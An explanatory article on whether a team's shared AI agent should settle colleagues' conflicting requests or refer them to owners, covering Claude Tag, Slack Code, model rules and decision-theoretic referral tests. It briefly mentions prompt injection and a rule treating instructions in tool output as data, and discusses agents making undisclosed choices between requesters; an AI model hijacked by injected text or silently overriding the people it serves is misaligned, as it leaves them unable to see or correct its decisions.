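# Should a shared AI agent settle colleagues' conflicting requests or refer them to people?

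## What a shared agent can do when requests conflict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools that let it do things such as read files, send messages, change code and book meetings. Many agents are personal assistants with one user each. A *shared agent* takes requests from several people and acts with access that their team has given it. Eventually, some of those requests will conflict. The agent can then *arbitrate*, settling the conflict without asking anyone, or *refer* the conflict, holding the disputed step and asking people to decide.

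A shared agent is a single agent with several principals, people whose own aims it has to serve. Ten colleagues who use the same assistant under their own accounts don't share an agent, because each copy has one person to satisfy. Any clash shows up outside the assistant, in the calendar or codebase that two copies both try to change. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses simulated workplaces to compare one agent for everybody with one agent per person. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent with several principals from one that works for one person and questions others for information. For example, an assistant that writes to six colleagues to find its user a meeting slot still has one principal.

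A personal assistant and a shared agent also differ in access. A personal assistant uses its user's permissions, so it can open the documents that she can open, and its work carries her name. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), which describes a product that works inside a team's Slack channels, explains that this doesn't work in a group because, when several people steer the agent at once, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones. The shared agent therefore gets its own accounts, which solves the access problem but doesn't settle whose instructions it should follow. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had such an agent in their chats and documents. One interviewee compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should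 be doing".

Suppose that one morning, customers of a business software company cannot log in. Ana, who leads support, tells the team's shared agent to publish an outage notice on the company's public status page immediately. Two minutes later Ben, the engineer responsible for releasing new versions safely, tells the agent to wait until he has checked the fix. Dana owns the status page. Chika, in finance, asked earlier for a report that the agent has not started.

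Ana, Ben and Chika are *requesters*, colleagues who give the agent a task or an instruction. Dana is the *owner*, the person with the right to decide the disputed matter. An owner need not be anyone's boss, and Dana may well be junior to both Ana and Ben. Research on these systems often uses rank instead of ownership. *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as a user's relative standing in the organization. Yang and colleagues also use a fixed hierarchy in their tests, but they call it a test parameter, not a recommendation. They argue that in a real deployment, authority should come from explicit policy about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

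### Three kinds of conflict

Two or more requests *conflict* when the agent cannot carry out all of them as stated. Ana and Ben have given contradictory instructions about one notice. It cannot be both on the page and off it, so a faster agent or a bigger budget would not resolve the conflict.

Chika's report conflicts with the work on the outage in a different way, because the two compete for limited time or money. The requests don't contradict each other, and with another hour the agent would do both. The scarce resource need not be the agent's own time, since a program can often run several jobs in parallel. In one of the settings that Paliskara and colleagues built, researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text by which providers meter the use of a model, and the allowance is smaller than their jobs need. In another, four programmers each want a correction merged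 before a release freeze, but the one or two machines that test the code cannot test all four in time. The people making the requests can easily miss conflicts like these. Ben can check the status page against what he asked for, but Chika cannot tell a report that took a long time from one that the agent put behind two other jobs.

The remaining kind of conflict is between a new request and a standing instruction, which holds until somebody changes it. Suppose Dana told the agent in the spring that no notice may name a supplier, and Ana now wants the notice to name the hosting company. Dana is absent and may have forgotten her instruction. The agent therefore has to establish whether the instruction is still in force or a later decision has replaced it, which Zhuang and colleagues call temporal validity. It also matters who gave the instruction. If Ana had given it, the agent could treat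 her new request as a change of mind, but she has no authority to change Dana's instruction.

Researchers on smart homes drew similar distinctions years before language models could use tools. Homola and Patkos (2014), in *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments*, reproduce a taxonomy that sorts conflicts by source, such as a resource or a policy, and by whether they arise within one user, between users, or between a user and the space. *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2020) gives everyday examples in which several people want the same television or a phone rings in a room with a silence policy. The television example is a case of competition, and the silence policy works like Dana's instruction.

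The taxonomy also sorts conflicts by whether the system detects them beforehand, as they occur, or only afterwards. If Ben's message arrives after the notice has gone out, the agent can only leave the notice up or take it down. Homola and Patkos distinguish conflicting goals from conflicting beliefs about the situation. They suggest dealing with the beliefs first, since that may remove the conflict between goals. They had networks of devices in mind, but the same could happen between Ana and Ben. Ben may believe that the outage affects a handful of test accounts, while Ana has four hundred complaints in her queue. Once he sees the queue, he may no longer want to wait.

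### Five possible responses

An agent that notices a conflict can respond in five ways. They differ in who decides, who finds out about the conflict, and what work is paused in the meantime.

| Response | Who decides | Who learns of the conflict | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a priority rule | Whoever made the rule, before the conflict arose | Nobody, unless the agent reports it | The request that loses |
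| Use judgement | The agent | Nobody, unless the agent reports it | The request that loses |
| Act and notify | The agent at first, then anyone affected who objects | Everyone affected, right after the step | The request that loses, until someone objects |
| Ask the requesters | The requesters, if they can agree | The requesters | The disputed step, until they agree |
| Ask an owner | The owner | The owner, and the requesters if someone tells them | The disputed step, until the owner answers |

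**A priority rule** fixes in advance which request prevails. If the team has adopted first come, first served, the notice goes out at once because Ana wrote first, and Ben's request fails. If the rule is instead that the release engineer's word prevails during an outage, the notice waits. In both cases people made the decision before anyone knew about this outage, and the agent only has to work out that the rule applies. Unless the team also requires the agent to report conflicts, it doesn't have to tell Ana or Ben that there was one, and Ben might find out by opening the status page.

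**Judgement** is what remains when the team has no rule, or when its rules do not reach the case. Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows where the difference lies. Among the actions that the team's policy permits, the agent looks for the action $a$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i U_i(a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that user's interests. Suppose publishing now is worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Ben, while waiting is worth 2 to Ana and 8 to Ben. With equal weights of 1, publishing scores 11 and waiting scores 10. If Ben's weight rises to 1.5 and Ana's stays at 1, waiting scores 14 and publishing 11.5. The weights can therefore decide the outcome, and in the formula they come from outside the agent. A priority rule is one way for people to supply them. It can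 also work as a hard constraint that rules out any action that satisfies a lower-ranking request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranking one.

When the agent uses judgement, nobody has given it weights, so its choice in effect sets them, even if it never uses numbers. It might publish the notice because customers who cannot log in deserve to know, or just as easily hold it back because a wrong notice would do more harm than a late one. Yang and colleagues warn that models trained on conversations with a single user may instead favour whoever words a request most assertively, which would be a worse reason. If the agent doesn't disclose its choice, Ana and Ben cannot tell whether its reasons were good.

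**To act and notify** is to take a step that the agent can reverse, tell everyone affected, and undo the step if someone objects. The agent could put a short notice on the status page, leave the e-mail to subscribers unsent, and write to Ana, Ben and Dana to explain what it did and why. If Ben objects, the agent removes the notice. The agent can act without waiting for an answer, but Ben has to read the message and object in time, and he may be busy checking the fix. The response also depends on how reversible the step is. The agent can't take back an e-mail to every customer, but it can mostly undo a web notice by removing it, except for customers who read it in the ten minutes it was up. Holding the notice and telling everyone would also be a form of act and notify, because the agent can end the hold at any time, although customers will have gone without news until then.

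**Asking the requesters** leaves the decision to the two people who disagree. The agent writes to Ana and Ben together, sets out what each has asked for, and holds the notice until they agree. Their discussion would bring out any difference in what they know. It may also show that Ana only needs customers to know that the company is aware of the problem, and that Ben only objects to promising when the service will return. A notice without a time would then suit them both. But they may fail to agree, or one of them may not answer, and then the agent is back where it started with less time left. Holding the notice also favors Ben, who gets what he asked for as long as the question stays open.

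A shared agent can keep working while people settle a conflict. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the reverse arrangement, in which several agents depend on one person, but the options it gives each agent also apply here. An agent that lacks information can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. The team's agent could look for an earlier decision about outage notices before it writes to anyone. While it waits for Ana and Ben, it could start on Chika's report, which she would then get sooner.

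**Asking an owner** means referring the decision to Dana. She owns the status page, so she can settle the conflict alone, and her answer binds both Ana and Ben. She may know less about the outage than either of them, so the agent needs to give her the facts along with the two requests. Ana and Ben learn of the conflict only if the agent or Dana tells them; otherwise Ana sees only that her notice has not appeared. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the corresponding step, *Escalate*, stops the agent's execution, not just one step, until the higher authority responds. If the same run of the agent were also handling Chika's report, that would wait for Dana too. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) discusses AIs that deal with one another on behalf of different colleagues, and says that decisions beyond the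 authority people have delegated to the AI should go back to the people responsible. On that view, the agent would first need to find out whether anyone has given it a say over what appears on the status page.

A team can also have the agent try several responses in order. The agent might first ask Ana and Ben, then ask Dana if they have not agreed within five minutes, and apply a priority rule if Dana cannot be reached.

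### Four considerations

Designers of smart homes already faced a version of this choice: Homola and Patkos describe a balance between a system that needs as little human intervention as possible and users who feel confident that they are in control. For an agent that serves a team, the considerations are these:

- **Throughput** is the amount of requested work that the agent finishes in a given time, and it suffers when a disputed step, or other work that depends on it, stands still until somebody answers.
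- **Fairness among requesters** concerns the grounds on which one person's request gives way to another's, and whether the same person keeps losing.
- **Hidden discretion** is a choice between requesters that the agent makes without telling those affected that there was a choice, as when it puts Chika's report last and she never learns that there was an order.
- **The burden on people** is the time and attention that the agent's questions and notifications take from Ana, Ben and Dana, each of whom has other work and perhaps other agents with questions of their own.

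## What developers' rules and product documentation say

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models run many of these agents, each publish general rules about whose instructions a model should follow. Companies that offer shared agents also publish documentation on how the agents work in a team. Ana and Ben can learn from these texts how the companies intend an agent to respond, but they can only find out whether it does by testing it.

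### Rules for the models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes operators, who deploy the model and write its standing instructions, from users, who talk to it. Operators normally get more trust. If there are several users and the operator explains how much authority each has, Claude should generally respect that. One user might direct a project's design, for example, and another its resources. Anthropic compares this to the norms of a complex human organization.

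That covers users with different authority, provided the operator has told Claude about the differences. Ana and Ben have equal standing unless somebody declares that release engineers outrank support during an outage. For users with equal standing, the passage offers only the comparison with human organizations, which settle such disputes in many ways. The ranking of operators above users doesn't help either. In Anthropic's developer documentation, *Mid-conversation system messages*, messages marked as the user's have a different priority from those marked as the operator's, but Ana's and Ben's messages would presumably both be marked as the user's.

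The constitution is more useful on whether to stop and ask. Anthropic acknowledges there that waiting for a person can delay a long task considerably, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic also asks for special caution just before destructive steps, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. In the outage, this would favor something like acting on the web notice and notifying people, but asking before sending any e-mail to all customers. Claude would still have to decide whose answer counts if Ana and Ben answer differently.

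OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one supersedes the earlier. That makes sense when one person changes her mind. But Ana and Ben are both users, so under a literal reading Ben prevails because he wrote two minutes later, and Ana can prevail again by repeating her request. The rule applies regardless of who sent each message, so it covers two users of equal standing only incidentally. OpenAI also wants the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a clarifying question, but that advice is for unclear requests, and Ana's and Ben's are both clear.

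The Model Spec also says that text inside a quotation, a file or a tool's output has no authority by default, and that the model should treat any instructions in it as information. A developer who builds an agent for a group can therefore pass Ben's message to the model as a user's instruction or as quoted material about Ana's task, and this choice determines whether Ben can redirect the work. Anthropic's shared agent, Claude Tag, includes a version of each arrangement.

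### A thread that anyone can steer

A task in Claude Tag starts when somebody mentions @Claude in a Slack channel. For anything longer than a quick answer, Claude opens a thread under the message. The thread gets its own session, a continuing run of work with its own context and a temporary computer. Claude posts a checklist, ticks off items as it goes, and puts the result in the thread. It reads new replies while it works, and Anthropic tells users that anyone in the channel can redirect the task by replying, whoever started it. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* states that "a reply from any of you counts as direction".

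Anthropic recommends this way of working as well as permitting it. Under the heading "Share control", it advises people to redirect a colleague's thread, add what the colleague didn't know, or build on the result. In its example, Jordan asks what is left to do before a launch, Sam replies four minutes later that the summary should include some vendor quotes, and Claude adds them without anyone having to start again. But Sam's request adds to Jordan's, and Jordan presumably wants the quotes too. The example would be more informative about conflicting requests if Sam had told Claude to drop the summary.

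People who regret a message have to take it back in a new reply. If Ben edits his message, Claude receives a note with the old and new wording, but the edit doesn't steer the task as a reply would. If he deletes it, Claude gets no notice and keeps the version it has read. A Stop button in the thread halts the work, and Claude then posts a line naming the person who pressed it, but anyone can restart the work by mentioning Claude again. Ana, who wrote the first message in the thread, can close the session by deleting that message, which Ben normally can't do. Anything Claude has already published stays published.

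Standing instructions also belong to the channel. If Dana asks Claude to remember her rule against naming suppliers, the rule goes into the channel's memory, which isn't organized by person. Anthropic explains that it then applies to everybody's threads there. Anyone in the channel can read the memory, correct it or have Claude forget an entry. The memory can include who owns what, so Claude may well have a record that the status page is Dana's, but Ana could change that record as easily as the rule about suppliers. Any member can also give instructions that affect how Claude treats everyone. In Anthropic's example, one member tells Claude to reply only to direct mentions, and it then does so for the whole channel.

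Dana can protect her rule better by putting it in the channel's configuration page, because instructions there outrank the channel's memory. Members can also edit that page by default, but an administrator can make it read-only for them. However, a running thread keeps the custom instructions it started with, so a rule that Dana adds during an outage would apply only to new threads.

It is harder to establish how much colleagues can see of Claude's reasons. Everyone in the channel can read the thread, including the checklist and the result. An earlier version of Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* said that each delivery also ended with a link to the full record of the work, including every use of a tool, and that anyone in the channel could open it. The current version doesn't mention the link, although the best-practices tutorial still advises users to open the session and look at the steps.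 Anthropic keeps a transcript of each session, which it describes as holding the messages Claude was shown and who sent them. An organization on the Enterprise plan can read the transcripts through a compliance interface, if it has enabled one. An auditor could therefore find out later that Claude had seen Ben's message before it published Ana's notice, but Ben might have only the checklist of completed steps, which needn't include the reason for preferring one colleague to another.

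Claude Tag is also in public beta, and Anthropic warns that its behavior may change before general release. The tutorial says that editing a sent message has no effect, but the current documentation says Claude receives a note of every edit. A team that wants to rely on such a detail should test it in its own channel first.

### Slack Code and Devin

In August 2026, Slack launched a similar arrangement for programming called Slack Code, which gives an agent and a team a temporary channel for one project. The agent may come from another company, such as Anthropic, GitHub or Cognition. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal and into the group chat*, reports that whole teams can watch, steer and review the work. The channel has tabs for the agent's current plan and for its changes to the code. If colleagues' requests conflict, someone who reads the plan could object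 before the agent acts.

Cognition demonstrated its agent Devin in this setting. Someone reported a broken feature, and Devin investigated, proposed a fix and tagged the code's owner. A designer then posted a design file in the channel mid-task, and Devin incorporated it. Tagging the code's owner is a small step toward referring decisions to the right person, since the agent has to work out who that is. However, as in Anthropic's example, the designer added to the task without contradicting anyone. Companies also choose what their launch demonstrations include, so this one shows that Devin can accept a second person's contribution but is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

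Slack's help page explains how to create a public or private code channel and how to search for agent sessions by criteria such as status or who started them. The "Needs attention" status would let a team find an agent that has stopped to ask something. The page has no instructions for a team whose members disagree. Slack may be unable to give any, because it supplies the channel and leaves the agent's behavior to the agent's maker. Cognition's Jeff Wang told reporters that a person still approves every merge, the step that adds a change to the shared code. That approval gives someone a chance to catch a conflict that the agent has settled badly, but Wang suspected that merges might go through automatically within the next year.

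### Ana and Ben in the open thread

Suppose Ana asks Claude Tag for the outage notice, and Ben replies in her thread telling it to wait. If Claude is still drafting, both messages count as direction. Anthropic's pages on steering, good habits, memory and response settings don't cover messages that contradict each other.

On the plainest reading of "redirect", the latest reply prevails. If Claude holds the notice for Ben, Ana then insists, and Ben objects again, the outcome depends on who wrote last when Claude is ready to publish. This is arguably a worse priority rule than first come, first served, because either of them can change the result by sending another message. But Anthropic doesn't state such a rule, and Claude might just as well ask.

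The closest thing to official guidance is Anthropic's advice that users tell Claude which decisions it may make alone and which it must bring back to them. Without such instructions, Claude judges each case itself. Anthropic warns that it may then make a change that the user wanted to see first, or ask so often that it spends most of the task waiting. Anthropic thus leaves the choice between arbitrating and referring to the user, which works well when there is only one. Colleagues who share Claude could disagree about this choice too, for example if Ana told it to publish without checking and Ben told it to bring every notice to him.

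*Claude Tag*, an entry on a personal website, gives a more definite account, in which Claude distinguishes the person who began a conversation from those who join it and waits for a resolution when people disagree. If that is right, the product asks the requesters to decide, or at least leaves the decision to them. The entry gives no example of such a disagreement, and Anthropic's documentation of the product doesn't repeat the claim. The claim is a reasonable guess about the intended behavior, but a weak basis for deciding how to handle an outage.

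The open thread does have one clear advantage. Ana and Ben can see each other's messages, so both can tell there was a conflict, whatever Claude does. This holds only if they write in the same thread. Each thread is a separate session, and sessions don't share their state directly, so if Ben posts his warning elsewhere in the channel, Claude has to notice that it concerns Ana's notice. Anthropic has worked on this problem. In August 2026, it announced in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* that Claude looks at all the messages in a channel, so that an update reaches the work it relates to.

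If Claude makes that connection, Ben's message reaches the right session even though he put it in the wrong place. If it doesn't, people may never find out. Anthropic wants Claude to stay silent on most messages in most channels, and it grades Claude's decisions to speak on criteria such as usefulness, confidence and whether a person is better suited to respond. This spares people needless interruptions, but it also means Ben can't infer much from silence. Claude may have held the notice, or it may have decided that his message was about something else. The risk that Claude makes a decision Ben can't see is higher here than in the thread, where he could at least watch the checklist.

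Even a message that Claude sends openly can mislead people about who decided to send it. When someone in a thread asks Claude to post in another channel, Claude adds a line saying it is posting on behalf of whoever last addressed it in the thread, and names that person. If Ana asks Claude to announce an outage in a company-wide channel, Ben then tells it to wait, and Claude posts anyway, the line could name Ben as the person behind the announcement.

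Chika's report would fare better than in the original example because it would have its own thread. Claude can run many threads at once, so the report need not wait for the outage work to end. The two requests would instead compete for the attention of the people who check the results. Anthropic points out that threads needing a user's judgment reach that user one at a time, and advises reviewing several in one sitting. The requests could also compete for budget, since administrators can cap what a channel spends.

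### A task that only its starter steers

Ana's authority over the task changes if Claude needs to use her accounts. Claude ordinarily uses its own accounts for channel tasks. Since 24 September 2026, according to the personal website, it can also use a requester's personal connectors there, which link her Claude account to services such as her calendar or e-mail. According to Anthropic's documentation of personal connectors, Claude is meant to take direction only from the requester while it works on a task that uses them, and other people's messages in the thread reach it "as information about the task, not as instructions".

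Suppose the channel has no access to the status page and Ana has connected her own login. Claude first shows her a prompt that only she can see. She can allow Claude to use her account, allow it but review every result before it appears in the channel, or refuse. If she allows it, Claude works with her permissions and records its actions under her name. Ben's request to wait no longer counts as a direction. Only Ana can see the Stop button, and Ben cannot open the session that contains the detailed work.

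Ben's message may still affect the result. An agent that treats it as information can learn that the fix is unchecked, and a sensible agent would tell Ana before publishing, though Anthropic doesn't promise that it will. Ana might see the message in the thread herself, but she has four hundred complaints to deal with and may miss it.

Anthropic chose this design for security. It groups colleagues' messages with web pages and comments on code, any of which might contain text written to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Without the restriction, a colleague could use Ana's request to reach documents that only she may open. The restriction makes sense for her calendar, where she should have the final say. But a status page belongs to the company, and the restriction gives Ana control over it only because the agent is using her login. Ben would have had that control if he had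 started the task with his own login.

Anthropic states without qualification that other people's requests cannot use Ana's connectors, but says only that it designed Claude not to let their messages redirect her task. Software can presumably enforce the limit on access, while the limit on influence depends on how the model interprets messages, which it can get wrong.

| | Anyone steers | Starter steers |
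|---|---|---|
| Where it applies in Claude Tag | Ordinary tasks in a channel | Tasks that use the starter's own connectors |
| Ben's "wait" in Ana's thread | A direction, with no published rule for a clash with hers | Information about her task |
| Who can stop the work | People in the thread; Claude names whoever did | Ana |
| What colleagues can see | The thread, its checklist and the result | The result; only Ana can open the detailed work |
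| Dana's word on the status page | A direction like any other | Information about Ana's task |

Letting the person who starts a thread steer Claude removes the uncertainty about whom it should obey, but may only move the conflict elsewhere. Claude still carries out other people's requests in Ana's thread, using the channel's access. If the channel has a login for the status page, Ben can ask Claude to take down the notice it has just published for Ana. Claude would be following each person's instructions correctly, and the notice would go up and down, much as it would if Ana and Ben had separate personal assistants.

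Dana is the owner, but she has no special standing in either design unless someone gives it to her. A written instruction that all notices go to Dana would help, but Anthropic cautions that instructions guide Claude without restricting it, and that Claude can forget or override what people type. For a decision that must go to a particular person, Anthropic recommends a control outside the conversation. Its examples come from programming, where a repository can block a change until someone other than the requester approves it. The equivalent for the status page would be to let Claude draft notices but let only Dana publish them. No notice would then go out until Dana was available, whatever Ana and Ben told Claude.

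## Theory: when asking a person is worth the cost

If only Dana can publish notices, every notice goes to her, whether a mistake would mislead all of the company's customers or a handful of testers. Only some conflicts are worth interrupting a person for. A simple test from decision theory identifies them by comparing expected costs, in which the cost of each possible outcome is multiplied by its probability.

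Let $p$ be the chance that the agent would pick the right request, meaning the one that a well-informed owner would choose. Let $L$ be the loss if it picks the wrong one, $c$ the cost of interrupting a person, and $d$ the cost of the delay while the disputed step waits. An agent that arbitrates is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. An agent that refers pays $c+d$ every time, but avoids the loss if the person decides correctly. It should therefore refer when

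$$(1-p)L > c + d$$

Suppose the agent has an 85 percent chance of choosing correctly between Ana and Ben, interrupting someone costs $15 of their time, and the delay costs $60. If a wrong choice would cost $2,000, the expected loss from deciding is 0.15 × $2,000 = $300. Referring costs $75, so the agent should refer. If the outage affects only a few test accounts and a wrong choice would cost $200, the expected loss is $30 and the agent should decide, even though it is no more confident than before. With these numbers, referring is better when a wrong choice would cost more than $500.

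The same test sets a minimum level of confidence, $1-(c+d)/L$, below which the agent should ask. That minimum is 96.25 percent when the loss is 2,000 and 62.5 percent when it is 200. A fixed instruction such as "ask whenever you are less than 90 percent sure" would therefore make the agent ask too rarely in the first case and too often in the second. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes fixed thresholds on these grounds. Its method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it, and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Those tasks involved one user with an unclear request, so the results support the general approach but don't test it on conflicts between colleagues.

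The test also adds up everybody's losses, so it takes no account of whether the same person keeps bearing them.

### Earlier versions of the test

The idea is much older than language models. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a decision problem in which the machine could reject a character instead of naming it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then gave the best rule for rejecting and showed how errors fall as rejections rise. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives a modern version, in which the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. This is the referral test if abstaining means asking a colleague, at a cost of $c+d$.

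Franc and his co-authors also address the problem that people often can't put a price on abstaining. Dana may not know what an interruption costs her in dollars, but she can say that she is willing to settle one conflict in ten. They prove that capping either the share of cases passed on or the average loss in the cases the machine keeps leads to the same sort of rule, in which the machine ranks cases by expected loss and passes on those above a cutoff.

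The ranking depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the agent's doubt. An agent that is 60 percent sure about a lunch order, where a mistake costs 20, has an expected loss of 8. An agent that is 95 percent sure about an e-mail to all customers, where a mistake costs 10,000, has an expected loss of 500. If Dana will answer only one question, the agent should ask about the e-mail.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to office software. His example was LookOut, a program that read an incoming e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value given that probability. This produces two thresholds. The program did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

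Two thresholds suit Ana and Ben's conflict better than one, because wrongly publishing a notice and wrongly holding it may have different costs. Suppose wrongly publishing costs 2,000, wrongly holding costs 500, and asking still costs 75. The agent should publish if it thinks the chance that Ana is right is above 96.25 percent, and hold if it thinks the chance is below 15 percent. Otherwise it should ask. Horvitz pointed out that such thresholds change with circumstances. If Ana's complaints pile up and raise the cost of wrongly holding to 1,000, the lower threshold falls to 7.5 percent, and the agent should ask in some cases where it would previously have held the notice.

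### When the person asked may be wrong

So far the person always decides correctly. But Dana may be in a hurry, or know less about the outage than Ana and Ben do. If she is right with probability $s$, referring costs $c+d+(1-s)L$, and the test becomes

$$(s-p)L > c + d$$

Whether to ask Dana now depends on how much better her decision is likely to be than the agent's. Suppose a wrong decision loses 2,000 and the agent is right 85 percent of the time. If Dana is right 95 percent of the time, asking her reduces the expected loss by 200, which is more than the 75 it costs to ask. If she is right only 88 percent of the time, the reduction is 60 and the agent should decide. If she is no better than the agent, higher stakes don't strengthen the case for asking her.

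*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same comparison for a small model that can pass a problem to a larger one. The setting doesn't involve colleagues, and the paper's test on real models used only one pair of small models writing code, but the arithmetic is the same whether a model or a person gives the second opinion.

The revised test gives the agent a reason to prepare its questions well. If a clear summary of the facts raises Dana's chance of being right from 88 to 95 percent, the summary is worth 0.07 × 2,000 = 140, almost twice the cost of asking her. Asking only "Publish or wait?" saves her a minute of reading, but the higher chance of a wrong answer could easily outweigh that saving.

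What the agent asks about also matters. Dana can hardly be wrong about a matter of preference, such as how much the company wants to tell customers during an outage, because the choice is hers to make. But Ben probably knows more than she does about whether the fix works, and she could be wrong about it. The agent might get the facts from Ben and the decision from Dana, although Ben is also a party to the dispute and may describe the fix in a way that favors waiting.

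### Acting first and telling people

Act and notify avoids the wait but risks a late objection. Let $u$ be the cost of undoing the step, $q$ the chance that an objection comes too late, and $n$ the cost of the notice, including the time people spend reading it. If the agent chose wrongly and somebody objects in time, the team pays $u$. If the objection comes too late, it pays $L$. The expected cost is

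$$(1-p)\left[(1-q)u + qL\right] + n$$

With a loss of 2,000, an undo cost of 100, a one-in-five chance that the objection is late and a notice that costs 2, this comes to 0.15 × (80 + 400) + 2 = 74, about the same as the 75 that referring costs. The result is sensitive to $q$.

| Loss $L$ | Chance of a late objection $q$ | Decide without notice | Refer | Act and notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 30 | 75 | 20 |
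| 2,000 | 0.1 | 300 | 75 | 45.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 300 | 75 | 74 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 300 | 75 | 159.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 300 | 75 | 302 |

If Ben reads his messages promptly, the agent should post the web notice and tell him. If he is busy coding and has an even chance of missing the message, it should ask before posting. The last row describes an e-mail to every customer. Nobody can take that back, so notifying people after it is sent does nothing to limit the damage.

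At a loss of 200 dollars, act and notify is also cheaper than deciding silently. The agent was right not to ask, but a notice that takes 2 dollars' worth of reading gives Ana and Ben a chance to catch a mistake. If a notice cost 15 dollars, as much as an interruption, the total cost of act and notify would be 33 dollars, and deciding silently would be slightly cheaper.

The formula assumes that people object only when the agent has chosen wrongly. That is optimistic for a conflict, because one requester loses whichever way the agent chooses. Suppose that half of the agent's correct choices also draw an objection, and that each of these objections leads to a referral, which adds 75. The expected cost then rises by 0.85 × 0.5 × 75, or about 32, from 74 to 106. Act and notify is therefore more attractive when the losing side doesn't much mind, or in teams where people rarely object.

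### Why referrals cost more as they multiply

The delay from asking Dana depends on how many other questions she has to answer. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one person settles them one at a time in order of arrival, and the time each case takes varies randomly around an average. If she can settle $\mu$ cases an hour and $\lambda$ arrive, a case is settled on average $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ hours after it arrives. Suppose Dana can settle six cases an hour, so each takes ten minutes of her attention on average.

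| Arrivals per hour | Average time until a case is settled | Waiting that one more case adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 5 hours |
| 5.7 | 200 minutes | about 63 hours |

Going from 5 to 5.7 arrivals an hour more than triples the time. Dana can't save the spare time from a quiet hour for later, so she falls behind when several cases arrive together, and someone who is busy 95 percent of the time catches up very slowly. The last column shows the total extra waiting for everyone else's cases. This is a long-run average, so the waiting wouldn't all fall on one afternoon.

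If the 60 dollars of delay in the original example comes from the 20-minute wait, delay costs 3 dollars a minute. At 5 arrivals an hour, referring a case costs 15 + 180 = 195 dollars, less than the expected loss of 300 dollars from arbitrating. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, referring costs 615 dollars, so the agent should decide for itself, even though its confidence and the stakes have not changed. If the other cases are equally urgent, the agent should already decide for itself at 5 arrivals an hour, because referring the case adds five hours to their combined waiting time. That costs another 900 dollars and brings the total to 1,095 dollars.

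An agent that considers one conflict at a time leaves out that 900. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows that when several agents share one person, a policy that ignores congestion tends to ask too much and search too little. Its proposed policy counts the delay each question causes every other task as a loss from asking, calculated for one pair of tasks at a time. If the person is available half of the time, and two tasks that can only wait for her lose 4 and 1 per period of waiting, she should answer the one losing 4 first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her adds a loss of 2. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible loss on average, and its losses were 18 to 31 percent lower than those of three common rules for when to ask.

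The simulations assume that the agents know how urgent each task is and how likely a search is to succeed. A real agent would have to estimate both, so the savings would presumably be smaller.

Organizations had to decide which problems workers should pass up before they had AI agents. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001), an economic analysis of workers who can handle different ranges of tasks, finds that a hierarchy saves money by leaving most tasks to less skilled workers, but may delay tasks that have to pass through several layers. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explains that when it is hard to find out who knows the answer to a problem, production workers learn to solve the common and easy ones, and specialists deal with the exceptions. By this reasoning, a shared agent should handle the conflicts that come up every week and refer the unusual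 ones to a person.

The comparison is imperfect because a worker in such a firm passes a problem upward when she can't solve it, whereas an agent can always produce some decision and may treat an exceptional conflict as an ordinary one. Garicano's account is also about knowledge, but Dana may need to decide even a familiar question because the decision is hers.

### Asking less often and at better times

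By searching the records first, an agent can reduce the burden of asking without taking more decisions away from people. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has an even chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds 30 percent of the time, but after one failure the chance falls to 21 percent, because the failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. How long to keep searching depends on how burdensome it is to notify the person. An agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if notifying the person is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, but only after three failed searches if it is as bad as eight.

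The agent can also search while it waits, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. When the agent has other work, the best policy can be to ask sooner. If it works on Chika's report while it waits, Dana's answer may arrive before the agent needs it, whereas searching would take time away from the report. The paper therefore warns against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

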